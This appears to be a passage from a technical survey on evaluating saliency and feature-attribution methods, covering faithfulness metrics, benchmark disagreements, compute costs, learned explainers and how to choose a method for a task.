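| $b$ | 1.5, 0 (average 0.75) | 2, 2 (average 2) |

With a fill-in of 0, an attribution that ranks $a$ first does better on the test. With a fill-in of 0.5, one that ranks $b$ first does better, because $a$ already equals 0.5 and replacing it changes nothing. Integrated Gradients ranks $a$ first with a baseline of 0 and $b$ first with a baseline of 0.5. Each version therefore does better when the fill-in value matches its baseline.

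Gevaert and colleagues compare three ways to replace a pixel's value. Using the average of the training data barely changes pixels that were already close to it. Random values destroy the information more reliably but add speckle unlike anything in the training images. Blurring avoids the speckle but can leave shapes visible. The researchers delete at most 15% of the pixels to limit the effect of unnatural images.

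Infidelity tests whether an attribution predicts the effect of random changes $I$ to the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\Big(\sum_i \phi_i I_i - \big[f(x) - f(x - I)\big]\Big)^2\Big].$$

Lower infidelity is better. For $3a + b$, the gradient (3, 1) predicts every change exactly, so it scores 0. Input times gradient gives (1.5, 1), which predicts that lowering $a$ by 0.1 will lower the output by 0.15, when the real drop is 0.3. Attributions do well on this form of infidelity when they measure rates of change, but do well on deletion when they measure contributions compared with the fill-in value.

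### Removing features and retraining

A network's output on an altered image may reflect the image's strange appearance as well as the missing information. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019 to address this problem. ROAR removes the pixels that a saliency method scores highest from all the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger loss of accuracy counts in favour of the saliency method. Many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random.

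Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their study because the retrained network can learn to use different parts of the image. If a photograph contains two clues, either of which is sufficient, and the original network uses only one, a faithful map marks that one. Removing it may not reduce the retrained network's accuracy, since that network can learn to use the other.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) traces part of ROAR's poor results to negative scores. Suppose pointed ears add 1 to a network's raw score for "cat" and 3 to its raw score for "lynx". The ears then lower the probability of "cat", so they can get a negative attribution in a photograph of a cat. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so it leaves the ears in place, and the new network can learn to recognise cats by them.

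An alternative to ROAR keeps the highest-scoring pixels and removes the rest before retraining. Both tests were run on three small image datasets with 90% of the pixels removed. Under ROAR, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all scored worse than random, and Integrated Gradients ranked first of the three methods on one dataset and last on another. Under the keep-and-retrain test, it ranked first on all three datasets.

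A variant that uses less compute retrains only the network's last layer. The next table shows the gap between accuracy with the important pixels kept and accuracy with them removed, combined over removal levels from 10% to 90%. A larger gap is better, and zero means that overall accuracy is the same in both cases. Smoothed Integrated Gradients averages over noisy copies of the image, and Expected Gradients averages over many baselines. Swin is a vision transformer.

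| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 39.5 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.5 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Expected Gradients | – | – | – | 20.7 | 15.6 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | – | – | – | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Integrated Gradients does well in every column but the last, where it is barely better than a random order. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gradient may be almost flat along most of the path from the baseline, or that interacting features may cancel out, as in the earlier XOR example. Adding noise moves the path off the straight line, which may explain why the smoothed version still works.

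The argument for the new tests is partly circular. For theoretical reasons, the researchers expected Integrated Gradients to win, and they treated its wins as a sign that the tests work. They also removed pixels by setting them to the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which favours that method. Its failure on Swin is more convincing evidence because it occurred despite this advantage.

### When the data or the network changes

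*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that tests 17 methods on images and 3D volumes such as medical scans. It also tests the 14 of them that apply to point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. For each kind of data, it uses three datasets and three networks. The researchers scored 326,790 maps with 20 measures, 11 of which assess faithfulness. The table gives average ranks on those 11, where 1 is best.

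| Method | Images (of 17) | Volumes (of 17) | Point clouds (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 4.8 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Input × gradient | 7.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |

LIME has the worst average rank on images and the best on point clouds. Klein and colleagues point out that LIME depends on how well the patches suit an image or volume, and that point clouds have fewer dimensions. They found that rankings within one kind of data mostly carried over between datasets and networks. The main exceptions were LRP and the Grad-CAM family, whose ranks changed more with the network.

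They recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it does well on both faithfulness and stability. The table supports this for images and volumes, but on point clouds its average rank of 8.0 is slightly worse than the midpoint of 7.5. Input times gradient performs more consistently across the three columns, but its maps are less stable when the input changes slightly.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, report less reassuring results across datasets and networks. They ran eight methods on 26 combinations of four image datasets, six convolutional networks and two orders of removal. The rank correlation exceeded 0.8 in 2 of 18 comparisons when only the network changed, and in 5 of 18 when only the dataset changed.

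Their threshold of 0.8 is fairly strict for eight methods. If one method moves four places and the others keep their order, the correlation falls to 0.76. Their overall leaderboard also shows some regularity. The difference between two methods' scores is the logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring one beats the other. Input times gradient scored 2.32, Integrated Gradients 2.07, DeepLIFT 1.08 and the plain gradient −0.05. Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients are therefore nearly tied, at odds of about 1.3 to 1, but input times gradient beats the plain gradient at odds of about 11 to 1.

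One possible reason for the difference is that LATEC combines more results. For each measure, it averages scores across datasets and networks and then ranks the methods. It then averages those ranks across measures. Averaging reduces noise, but it can also hide real differences between networks. Duan and colleagues compare individual cases, where both the noise and the differences are visible.

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on two networks and eight datasets, including street scenes, pets, lung scans and luggage X-rays. Two of its three measures compare the saliency map with a region marked by people or taken from the object's outline, so they measure plausibility. The third is insertion. The top method varied with the dataset, network and measure, but RISE came first in 28 of the 48 combinations and occlusion in another 11. By chance, each method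 would come first in about eight.

Many of those leads are small, and the insertion measure suits RISE because RISE also scores pixels by revealing parts of the image. In the medical results, the text describes Grad-CAM as better than the other methods on the lung and pancreas scans, but the results table ranks it last for overlap for both types of scan and both networks.

Medical images also changed the ranking in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets. The study used a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP (a model trained to match images with text), and averaged each method's ranks on six measures. With the ResNet-50, SmoothGrad led on eye images, guided backpropagation on skin images and the plain gradient on ultrasound. Grad-CAM led on four of the six kinds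 of image with the vision transformer, and occlusion on three with CLIP.

The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives reasons not to rely on these winners. Two of the six measures have identical values in every row, although one should measure confidence and the other accuracy, so the average counts the same result twice. On two medical datasets, the ResNet-50 assigned almost every image to one class. For ImageNet with the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's average rank is 2.67 in the main paper but 4.50 in the supplement, where guided backpropagation has a better average rank, 3.83.

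Gevaert and colleagues also found that results on one dataset don't always carry over to another. They tested more than a dozen methods on eight image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They used different networks for small, medium and large images, so some of the differences between datasets may be due to the network. They recommend running the measures again for each new use.

### When the measure changes

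Changing the measure can reverse a result even with the same network and images. In the supplement's results for ImageNet and ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the best insertion score of the eleven methods (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165). Its smooth maps reveal a whole region at once, which probably helps the network recognise the object early. But deleting one smooth region may disturb the network less than deleting scattered pixels.

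Conflicts like this are common. Duan and colleagues compared removing the most important pixels first with removing the least important first. The rank correlation between the two orders never exceeded 0.8 in nine comparisons. They also tried ROAD, which fills in removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours and was meant to make the two orders agree. The correlation still did not exceed 0.8 in any of four cases with two datasets and two networks. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier tests by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest on one measure was often ranked lowest on another.

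In LATEC, Klein and colleagues tested how much the eleven faithfulness measures disagree by checking whether a method's ranks on them varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, the ranks did so in 44% of cases. Expected Gradients passed this check every time and occlusion never did, so occlusion's average rank is a poor guide to how it will score on any one measure.

Averaging over many measures helps only if they provide separate evidence. On 3D volumes, three of LATEC's eleven faithfulness measures produced the same ranking of all 17 methods, so the average counts that ranking three times. Counting it once would move a method based on attention and LRP from second place to fifth.

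### Real differences, different questions or noise?

The ranking may change because the methods perform differently across tasks, because the measures test different properties, or because the measures are too noisy to rank the methods reliably.

Measures can disagree with no noise at all. Consider the model

$$f = 0.8\,(a \text{ OR } b) + 0.2\,c$$

with all three features at 1, so that the output is 1. One explanation names only $a$ as important, and another names only $c$. Sufficiency measures how much output is lost when only the named feature remains, and lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when that feature goes, and higher is better.

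| Explanation | Loss if only this feature remains | Loss if this feature goes |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.2 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Sufficiency ranks $a$ first because $a$ alone nearly preserves the output. Comprehensiveness ranks $c$ first because $b$ can replace $a$, but nothing can replace $c$. Insertion and deletion can give conflicting rankings for the same reason.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that "faithful" leaves open what the explanation claims about the model, which changes to the input test that claim, and how to combine the results. More precise measurement can't settle these choices. Decker and Tresp (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Incompatibilities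 in Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, point out that even versions of the same measure can lead to inconsistent conclusions. They propose an index of how systematically two measures conflict on a given image.

The rankings also show evidence of noise. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in how it treats ReLU units, and the vision transformer and CLIP models that Kowsar and colleagues ran on ImageNet have no ReLU units. The two methods should therefore produce the same maps on these models, and their insertion and deletion scores do match. But their infidelity scores on CLIP are 0.139 and 0.143, and this gap, which puts them two or three places apart among eleven methods, can only come from the measurement. Gevaert and colleagues' preprint, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), similarly reports that most measures ranked the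 methods inconsistently.

But random noise doesn't explain everything. When Duan and colleagues repeated their test at different stages of training one network, the rankings barely changed. If the measure were mostly random, they would have changed there too. The measure could still have a systematic error, because blank pixels may affect two networks differently for reasons unrelated to the saliency methods. Training the same network again from a new random start would be a stronger check, since the stages of a single training run have a lot in common.

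The finding that no method wins everywhere is weak evidence for choosing a method by task, because chance alone would almost always produce it. If eleven methods were equally good and chance decided the winner on each of six kinds of image, the probability that one method would win all six would be 1 in 161,051.

Large reversals with a plausible cause are much better evidence that rankings depend on the setting than the changing winners on medical images, where the scores have problems. Such reversals include LIME's move from last on images to first on point clouds and the failure of Integrated Gradients on Swin. There is also some evidence for good defaults. In Duan and colleagues' tests, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients consistently beat the plain gradient.

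### Planted triggers in photographs

Another way to test saliency maps on photographs is to plant a feature that is known to determine the classifier's answer. In 2023, researchers did this using image classifiers with trojans, hidden triggers that make a network give an answer chosen by an attacker. The correct map is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. The researchers ran 16 methods from the Captum library and measured the average absolute difference between each method's scores, which ranged from −1 to 1, and the correct map.

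Most methods usually beat a simple edge detector, but all except one almost always did worse than a map of all zeros. The exception was a simple method that Zeiler and Fergus had published a decade earlier.

The comparison with a blank map is a harsh test, because a map can show the trigger clearly and still have a higher average error. Suppose the trigger covers 4% of the image. A blank map is wrong by 1 on those pixels and correct everywhere else, so its average error is 0.04. A map that gives the trigger a score of 1 and everything else 0.05 has an error of 0.048, although anyone looking at it would see the trigger immediately. A map that marks only one pixel of the trigger has a lower error than the blank map, although a person could easily miss that pixel. A measure based on the order of the scores would rate the map with the 0.048 error as perfect, since every trigger pixel scores higher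 than every other pixel.

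## What does extra computation buy?

In Duan and colleagues' tests on photographs, input times gradient performed about as well as Integrated Gradients, which typically needs dozens of gradients instead of one. Running a model more often can make an estimate more precise or supply information that a single gradient lacks, such as what happens when several features are missing together, but it doesn't change what the score measures.

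### Counting model runs

The simplest measure of computation is how many times a method runs the model for one explanation. A gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass, so it needs a few times as much computation as a forward pass alone. The table assumes that every feature gets its own score.

| Method | 20 features | 140 features | 350,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, input × gradient | 1 gradient | 1 gradient | 1 gradient |
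| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 gradients | 50 gradients | 50 gradients |
| Occlusion | 21 evaluations | 141 | 350,001 |
| KernelSHAP, usual rule | 2,088 | 2,328 | 702,048 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | about $1.4 \times 10^{42}$ | $2^{350{,}000}$ |

Occlusion runs the model once on the original input and once with each feature removed. KernelSHAP usually uses $2n + 2048$ altered inputs for $n$ features. Exact Shapley values require evaluating all $2^n$ subsets, so each extra feature doubles the number of evaluations. At a thousand evaluations per second, one exact explanation takes about 17 minutes with 20 features and 35 years with 40.

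KernelSHAP's rule, which looks mild by comparison, doesn't keep the precision constant. It allows about 104 altered inputs per feature for 20 features, about 17 for 140 features, and about two for 350,000 features.

### How fast sampling error falls

Suppose a program estimates a Shapley value from $M$ random orders, and the feature's effect varies between orders with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance of an average of independent draws is $\sigma^2/M$, so the typical error is

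$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

Halving the error takes four times as many orders, and gaining one more decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

For AND with both features at 1, feature $a$ adds either 0 or 1 depending on whether it comes first or second, so its true score and $\sigma$ are both ½. The typical error is 0.1 with 25 orders, 0.05 with 100 and 0.01 with 2,500. With 25 orders, the program always ranks one feature above the other, although they matter equally, because each order gives the whole effect to one feature and 25 is odd. Running it again with a different random seed takes little computation and helps show whether a small lead is due to chance.

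Drawing the random orders independently also wastes evaluations. If the program follows each order with its reverse, a feature comes after some of the others in the first order and after the remaining ones in the second. The two effects measured for that feature then add up to twice its own effect plus its joint effect with each other feature. Their average is exactly the Shapley value, as long as no joint effect involves three or more features. With 20 features, one order and its reverse take 40 evaluations instead of 1,048,576.

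The shortcut of averaging over one feature order and its reverse fails for a product of three features. For $abc$ with all three at 1, the order $a, b, c$ and its reverse give average scores of ½, 0 and ½, while the Shapley values are ⅓ each. Shapley values therefore take little computation when the signal is additive or involves only pairs of features, but a lot when it involves larger combinations.

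Grouping features also saves runs. The SHAP library's program for images repeatedly cuts the picture into halves and computes a grouped version of the Shapley value for the pieces. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) show that with $d$ levels of cuts the number of evaluations grows like $4^d$, because there are $2^d$ pieces and the score of each one averages over about $2^d$ combinations of the others. Their method, *ShapBPT*, cuts along the picture's own structure instead. It first merges neighbouring pixels of similar colour into a tree of regions, then uses a fixed number of evaluations (100, 500 or 1,000) to split whichever region has the highest total score. They report that this locates objects with fewer evaluations than straight cuts do. The saving depends on the evidence lining up with the colour regions, and it probably shrinks when the signal is spread thinly over the whole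 image.

More samples reduce only the sampling error. For XOR with both features at 1, the estimated Shapley values converge to zero, even though the output depends on both features. Sampling a million feature orders instead of a hundred therefore doesn't help a reader who interprets these values as importance.

### Five methods on three synthetic tables

Katakam's benchmark reports both accuracy and time on the three synthetic tables described earlier: linear, nonlinear and interaction. It introduces a new method, AGOP-IxG, which adds a cheap filter to input times gradient. The filter comes from the gradients $g_i$ of the $n$ training rows:

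$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top.$$

The diagonal of this matrix records how strongly the model typically responds to each feature, and the other entries record which responses go together. The method keeps only the directions (eigenvectors) whose strength is more than 1% of the strongest one's. With $M_K$ for what remains, the score of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = (x_j - \bar x_j)\,(g M_K)_j,$$

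where $g$ is the gradient for the row in question and $\bar x_j$ is the training mean.

For example, if the training gradients are always 1 for one feature and randomly 0.2 or −0.2 for another, the diagonal entries of $M$ are 1 and 0.04, and the other entries are about zero. The filter then changes a gradient of (1, 0.2) to (1, 0.008), so the weaker feature almost vanishes.

Katakam compared this with four established methods. Integrated Gradients used 50 steps, and LIME used 1,000 altered copies of each row. "SHAP" here means DeepExplainer, not KernelSHAP. DeepExplainer combines DeepLIFT's rules with a comparison against 200 training rows. The next table gives each method's top-$k$ precision, averaged over four runs that each used new data and a new network, and its running time in seconds per dataset.

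| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interaction | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.643 | 0.440 | 0.467 | 0.01 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.895 | 0.514 | 0.521 | 0.02–0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.685 | 0.441 | 0.463 | 2 |
| LIME | 0.915 | 0.423 | 0.367 | 14–15 |
| SHAP | 0.801 | 0.515 | 0.478 | 33 |

Integrated Gradients takes about 200 times as long as input times gradient, and improves precision a little on the linear table and practically not at all on the other two. SHAP takes another 17 times as long and does improve precision, mostly on the linear and nonlinear tables. LIME is the clearest case where extra computation can't help, because it fits a straight line. That suits the linear table, but LIME has the lowest precision of any method on the interaction table, and more altered copies would only make it estimate the wrong line more exactly. LIME's lead over AGOP-IxG on the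 linear table is smaller than the variation between runs, and AGOP-IxG and SHAP are tied on the nonlinear table.

The values near 0.5 are not as poor as they look. In the nonlinear table, each class depends on only two or three features but $k$ is 5, so even a method that finds every relevant feature would score only about 0.5 to 0.65 because of ties at zero.

The methods differ more on the other two measures. Each cell gives the rank correlation with the ground truth, then the share of attribution on noise features.

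| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.521; 0.299 | 0.400; 0.461 | 0.431; 0.536 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707; 0.066 | 0.516; 0.244 | 0.534; 0.402 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559; 0.245 | 0.403; 0.453 | 0.432; 0.526 |
| LIME | 0.696; 0.172 | 0.358; 0.619 | 0.230; 0.629 |
| SHAP | 0.642; 0.160 | 0.511; 0.409 | 0.466; 0.496 |

AGOP-IxG leads everywhere on both, with a tiny fraction of SHAP's computation. For a lender that explains a million decisions a day, Katakam estimates about nine hours of computing with SHAP and less than two minutes with AGOP-IxG.

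There are reasons to be cautious about this lead. Katakam tested his own method on his own benchmark, and the ground truth comes from the rule that generated the data, not from the network. On the nonlinear and interaction tables, the network matched the label of every training row, including labels changed by random noise, but was right on only about 85% of new rows. It must have memorised some of that noise, quite possibly using the irrelevant features. Some of the attribution counted as error may therefore be faithful to the network, and a filter that removes it would describe the network less accurately even as it recovers the rule better. The filter also favours features that matter across the whole dataset. If a flag affects only 2% of loan applications, its score in those cases could shrink to a few per cent of what an equally strong but common feature gets, and those may be the cases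 an auditor cares about.

The lead disappears on real data. Katakam ran the ROAR test on census income and credit card default data, measuring the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of features removed (lower is better). All five methods scored between 0.394 and 0.401 on the first dataset and between 0.374 and 0.383 on the second. AGOP-IxG came last on one and third on the other. ROAR tests a single ranking for the whole dataset, so it reveals little about the quality of individual explanations, but anyone who only wants that ranking could use the method that needs the least computation on these datasets.

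### When the cheap method agrees with the costly one

Methods that need little computation and methods that need much more can also give similar rankings in larger models. In *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026) studied networks that make predictions from relational databases, where linked tables hold, for instance, races, drivers and results. They scored whole columns, not the features of one prediction. They used four databases with 21 to 140 columns, and each database supplied a classification task and a regression task.

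Single-column ablation, which needs the least computation of the four methods, is occlusion applied to a column. It replaces every value in the column with a typical one and averages the absolute change in the predictions. Two other methods estimate Shapley values, one using random orders (Monte Carlo) and the other using KernelSHAP with 3,000 subsets. The fourth learns a mask that keeps as few columns as possible while preserving the predictions.

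In regression, ablation and the two Shapley estimates, KernelSHAP and Monte Carlo, mostly ranked the columns similarly. The methods agreed much less in classification. The learned mask's rankings often differed from the others in both task types. KernelSHAP converged a median of 37 times faster than Monte Carlo, and ablation was a median of 9.3 times faster than KernelSHAP. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues conclude that ablation can often replace Shapley values.

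That is good advice for someone who wants Shapley values but lacks the computing power to calculate them, but it doesn't show that either ranking is correct. The three methods that agreed used the same replacement values, so a bad choice of "typical" value would skew all their results in the same direction. Two methods can agree perfectly and still miss something, as occlusion and the Shapley value did on the earlier sine curve. Removal tests didn't always show which ranking was better. For one network that predicted serious side effects in clinical trials, KernelSHAP and the learned mask disagreed noticeably about the top fifth of the columns (a similarity of 0.68 out of 1), yet their choices scored nearly the same when the researchers removed those columns or kept only them.

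The two Shapley estimates didn't always match each other either, especially lower in the ranking. The researchers attributed this to the different estimation methods, since both sets of scores had stopped changing. This is doubtful because two sound methods of estimating the same values should converge to the same scores. An average stops changing noticeably long before it is accurate. After 100 random orders, one more order shifts it by about $\sigma/100$, while its error is still about $\sigma/10$.

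The study also proves that computing its Shapley values exactly is #P-hard (no known algorithm does it in polynomial time), even for a linear model on a single table. Ordinary Shapley values for a linear model take only one multiplication per feature, but these are harder to compute because they measure the *absolute* change in the prediction. Suppose removing one column raises the prediction by 1 and removing another lowers it by 1. Removing either one shifts the prediction by 1, but removing both shifts it by 0, which is XOR again. The user's definition of importance can therefore add to the computation Shapley values require, even when the model is simple.

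### Paying once, in training

A learned explainer is a second network that produces an attribution in a single pass. FastSHAP, the model for several recent versions, trains it by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \hat\phi_i(x)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $\hat\phi_i(x)$ is the explainer's score for feature $i$ and $S$ is a random subset with KernelSHAP's weights. This is KernelSHAP's regression, except that one network learns to solve it for all inputs instead of starting afresh for each.

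For images, *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trained an explainer called AHA directly on the insertion and deletion scores. The table lists methods by time per map and shows the difference between those two scores (higher is better) for a vision transformer on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. LeGrad uses the gradients of attention weights, ViT-CX and TIS hide parts of the image, and MDA searches for the best-scoring order of patches for each image.

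| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 0.400 | 0.006 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| AHA | 0.473 | 0.016 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.369 | 0.251 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.527 | 0.547 |
| ViT-CX | 0.396 | 0.860 |
| TIS | 0.496 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 13.645 |

Slower methods do not reliably score higher. MDA takes over 2,000 times as long as LeGrad and scores only modestly higher, while TIS outscores MDA in a twelfth of the time. Under the protocol of MDA's own developers, however, MDA scores 0.624 and TIS 0.565, so the ranking of these two depends on the test. AHA leads partly because its training rewards the same scores used to compare the methods. On ROAD, which was not used in training, AHA scores only slightly higher than TIS (0.555 against 0.543). Refinement adjusts the explainer to a single image with a few more gradient steps,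 and the first three produce most of the gain.

Running a separate search on each image can also improve results, but it takes more computation. A plain greedy search over $m$ regions tries all of them, picks the best, tries the remaining $m - 1$, and so on, for $m(m+1)/2$ trials in all, or 1,275 with 50 regions. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, search from both ends of the ranking at once, which is 1.6 times faster, and report average improvements of 36.3% in insertion and 39.6% in deletion over other methods. Their search favors sets of regions that keep the model confident, which is close to what insertion measures. They also observe that image regions interact in more complex ways in larger models, where sampling would need more runs too.

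Whether a learned explainer saves time depends on how many maps the user needs. AHA took about 4.5 hours (16,200 seconds) to train and saves about 13.6 seconds per map compared with MDA, so it breaks even after about 1,190 maps. It breaks even with TIS after about 14,000 maps and with ViT-CX after about 19,000, but never with LeGrad. However, training used four graphics processors, while the per-map timings used one. Counted in processor time, the three break-even points rise to roughly 4,800, 56,000 and 77,000 maps.

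A bigger drawback is that the explainer's maps reflect the model it was trained on, even after that model changes. Schinagl and colleagues retrained their classifier on photographs in which a small white circle appeared with every pair of sunglasses. Its accuracy on sunglasses images with the circle rose to 100%, but the old explainer still highlighted the usual features of the class. The circle appeared in the maps only as refinement steps added gradients from the new classifier. A company that updates its model but not its explainer could therefore get convincing maps that describe the old model.

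Learned explainers have spread to other kinds of data. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. It needs one pass of the explainer and two of the network being explained. The same explainer works at every resolution, whereas the usual methods must be rerun for each one. For linear equations the correct attribution has a known formula, so the researchers could check the explainer against the exact answer. For heat flow it matched the formula except for a spike at one point, which came from a shortcut in the network itself. *GRAIL* (2026) replaces a slow, exact method for time series with a one-pass network that is somewhat less faithful. One early design couldn't tell positions in the series apart and learned only the average attribution.

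### Large language models

Each run of a large language model takes a lot of computation, so the savings matter more. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about pictures. Its attributions measure how much each part of the input shifts the answer towards what the model would say without the picture. The table compares KernelSHAP with the paper's learned explainer, Seq2SHAP, on an 8-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the correlation with the 1,500-run result on two sets of questions.

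| Method | Model runs | Seconds | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,500 | 23.37 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 850 | 13.42 | 0.999, 0.999 |
| KernelSHAP | 200 | 3.30 | 0.994, 0.996 |
| Seq2SHAP | 2 | 0.13 | 0.989, 0.991 |

At these speeds, 100,000 explanations would take 27 days with 1,500 runs each and under four hours with Seq2SHAP. However, the correlations make every row look better than it is. They compare one summary number per question, in which errors on individual words and patches can cancel out, and the learned scores add up to the exact total by construction. They also measure agreement with KernelSHAP, not with a known answer.

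Even 1,500 runs are enough only because the researchers shrank the images, which can take up more than a thousand tokens, and grouped the patches into about 16 blocks. Preparing the training data for Seq2SHAP then took 512 runs for each of about 9,750 questions, or some 5 million runs. Leaving aside the training itself, Seq2SHAP saves runs overall after about 3,300 explanations if the alternative needs 1,500 runs each, but only after about 25,000 if 200 runs would do.

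Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues point out that longer answers need not multiply the computation, because one run of the model over the question and the finished answer gives the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. They tested only one-token answers.

Timings for BERT, a much smaller language model, show how much speed depends on the program and its settings. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) measured 0.12 explanations per second for LIME, 0.20 for Integrated Gradients and 1.07 for SHAP. Integrated Gradients was about five times slower than SHAP in this test but 17 times faster in Katakam's benchmark. Mihaila's learned explainer, ExpNet, produced 13.9 explanations per second by turning 24 attention weights per token into a score. ExpNet was trained on words that people or another language model had marked as important, and it was tested against human markings, so its good results show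 that its explanations are plausible to people but not that they are faithful to the model.

More computation can also give a worse result. Shapley sampling was much slower than removing one token at a time, but it found the trigger word in Llama less reliably.

### When a method cannot run at all

Some methods need too much computation to run on large genetic datasets. In *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*, Meng, Sun and colleagues simulated people with 350,000 genetic variants each and tested which methods could find the 20, 100 or 500 that mattered. DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP ran on this data, but LIME, occlusion and feature ablation were computationally infeasible. All three were feasible on simulated data on the activity of 26,000 genes.

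Removing one variant at a time for 5,000 people takes 1.75 billion evaluations, or about two days at 10,000 per second, and the study repeated its simulations for seven kinds of relationship between variants and outcome, among other settings. The same three methods did run on variants from real cancer patients, so "infeasible" here probably means too slow to repeat that many times, rather than impossible to run once.

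EAR-FS and GRACES, which select features while the network trains, had the best results in the benchmark. *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection* describes GRACES as the most robust but computationally intensive, and EAR-FS as similarly accurate with much less computation. On the simulated variants, GRACES could run only up to a limited number of selected features.

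A user who needs removal-based scores at this scale has to reduce the number of removals. Removing whole genes instead of single variants would cut the runs to about 20,000 per person, but it would no longer show which variant in a gene matters. The user could also rank all the variants with one gradient and then remove only the top 100, one at a time, which takes 101 evaluations. That check can expose variants whose gradient scores were too high, but it can't recover a variant left out of the top 100 because the output is flat at that input.

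## How should a method be chosen for a task?

Many people choose a saliency method because it is popular. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with eight users, including researchers, a consultant and a computational biologist. All eight had chosen methods by popularity in earlier work, and two had also considered ease of implementation. They rarely considered whether a method suited their task, and they often worried that another would have been more accurate.

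A more deliberate choice takes seven steps:

1. State the question that the attribution has to answer.
2. List the signal structures that the task could plausibly have.
3. Simulate each of them, with data and a model like the real ones.
4. Score some random and trivial maps alongside the saliency methods.
5. Measure accuracy and running time.
6. Choose a method.
7. Check its attributions by changing inputs to the real model.

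The method should be chosen before anyone sees maps for the real data. Someone who compares several maps first may pick the one that looks most familiar, selecting for plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model.

### From a question to a simulation

The first step is harder than it sounds. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, point out that users have to pick a technique before they have seen any explanation. To do that well, they need to know what each technique can answer and to describe their own uncertainty in the same terms. If $E^*(\omega)$ is the set of techniques that would resolve the uncertainty $\omega$, the choice $\hat e$ fails when

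$$\hat e \notin E^*(\omega).$$

Vlases and Morrison propose using a language model to choose an explanation technique based on the user's question, and they sketch such a tool for medical images. They discuss broad kinds of explanation, such as heatmaps and similar past cases, so the tool would be less help in choosing between specific methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. They have not yet compared the tool with people choosing without it.

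A precise question sometimes determines the method. Suppose a lender wants to know how far an applicant's score would fall if one entry took its average value. Occlusion calculates exactly this, and with 20 entries it takes 21 evaluations of the model. Simulation is more useful when the exact calculation would take too long, or when the lender wants to know something that only a constructed task can confirm, such as which entries carry the signal.

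Some methods can be ruled out because they can't run on the model. *PnPXAI* (2025) automates this filter with a table of data types and network parts. For a ResNet-50 in a task that combines images and text, it suggests nine candidates, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients. The filter shows only which methods apply, so the user still has to rank them.

One way to make a simulation realistic is to keep the real inputs and replace only the labels. The lender could take its applications, with their correlations intact, and compute new labels from a weighted sum of five columns in one scenario and from products of columns in another. It would then train the same kind of network with the same settings, and check that the network had learned the labeling rule before scoring any saliency method.

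For small tables, this takes little computation. In Katakam's benchmark, training one network took about a minute on a single graphics processor, and running all five methods took about 50 seconds. Three scenarios with four runs each would therefore take around 22 minutes. Katakam suggests that software that builds models automatically could use such scores to select or tune a saliency method for each model, but did not test this.

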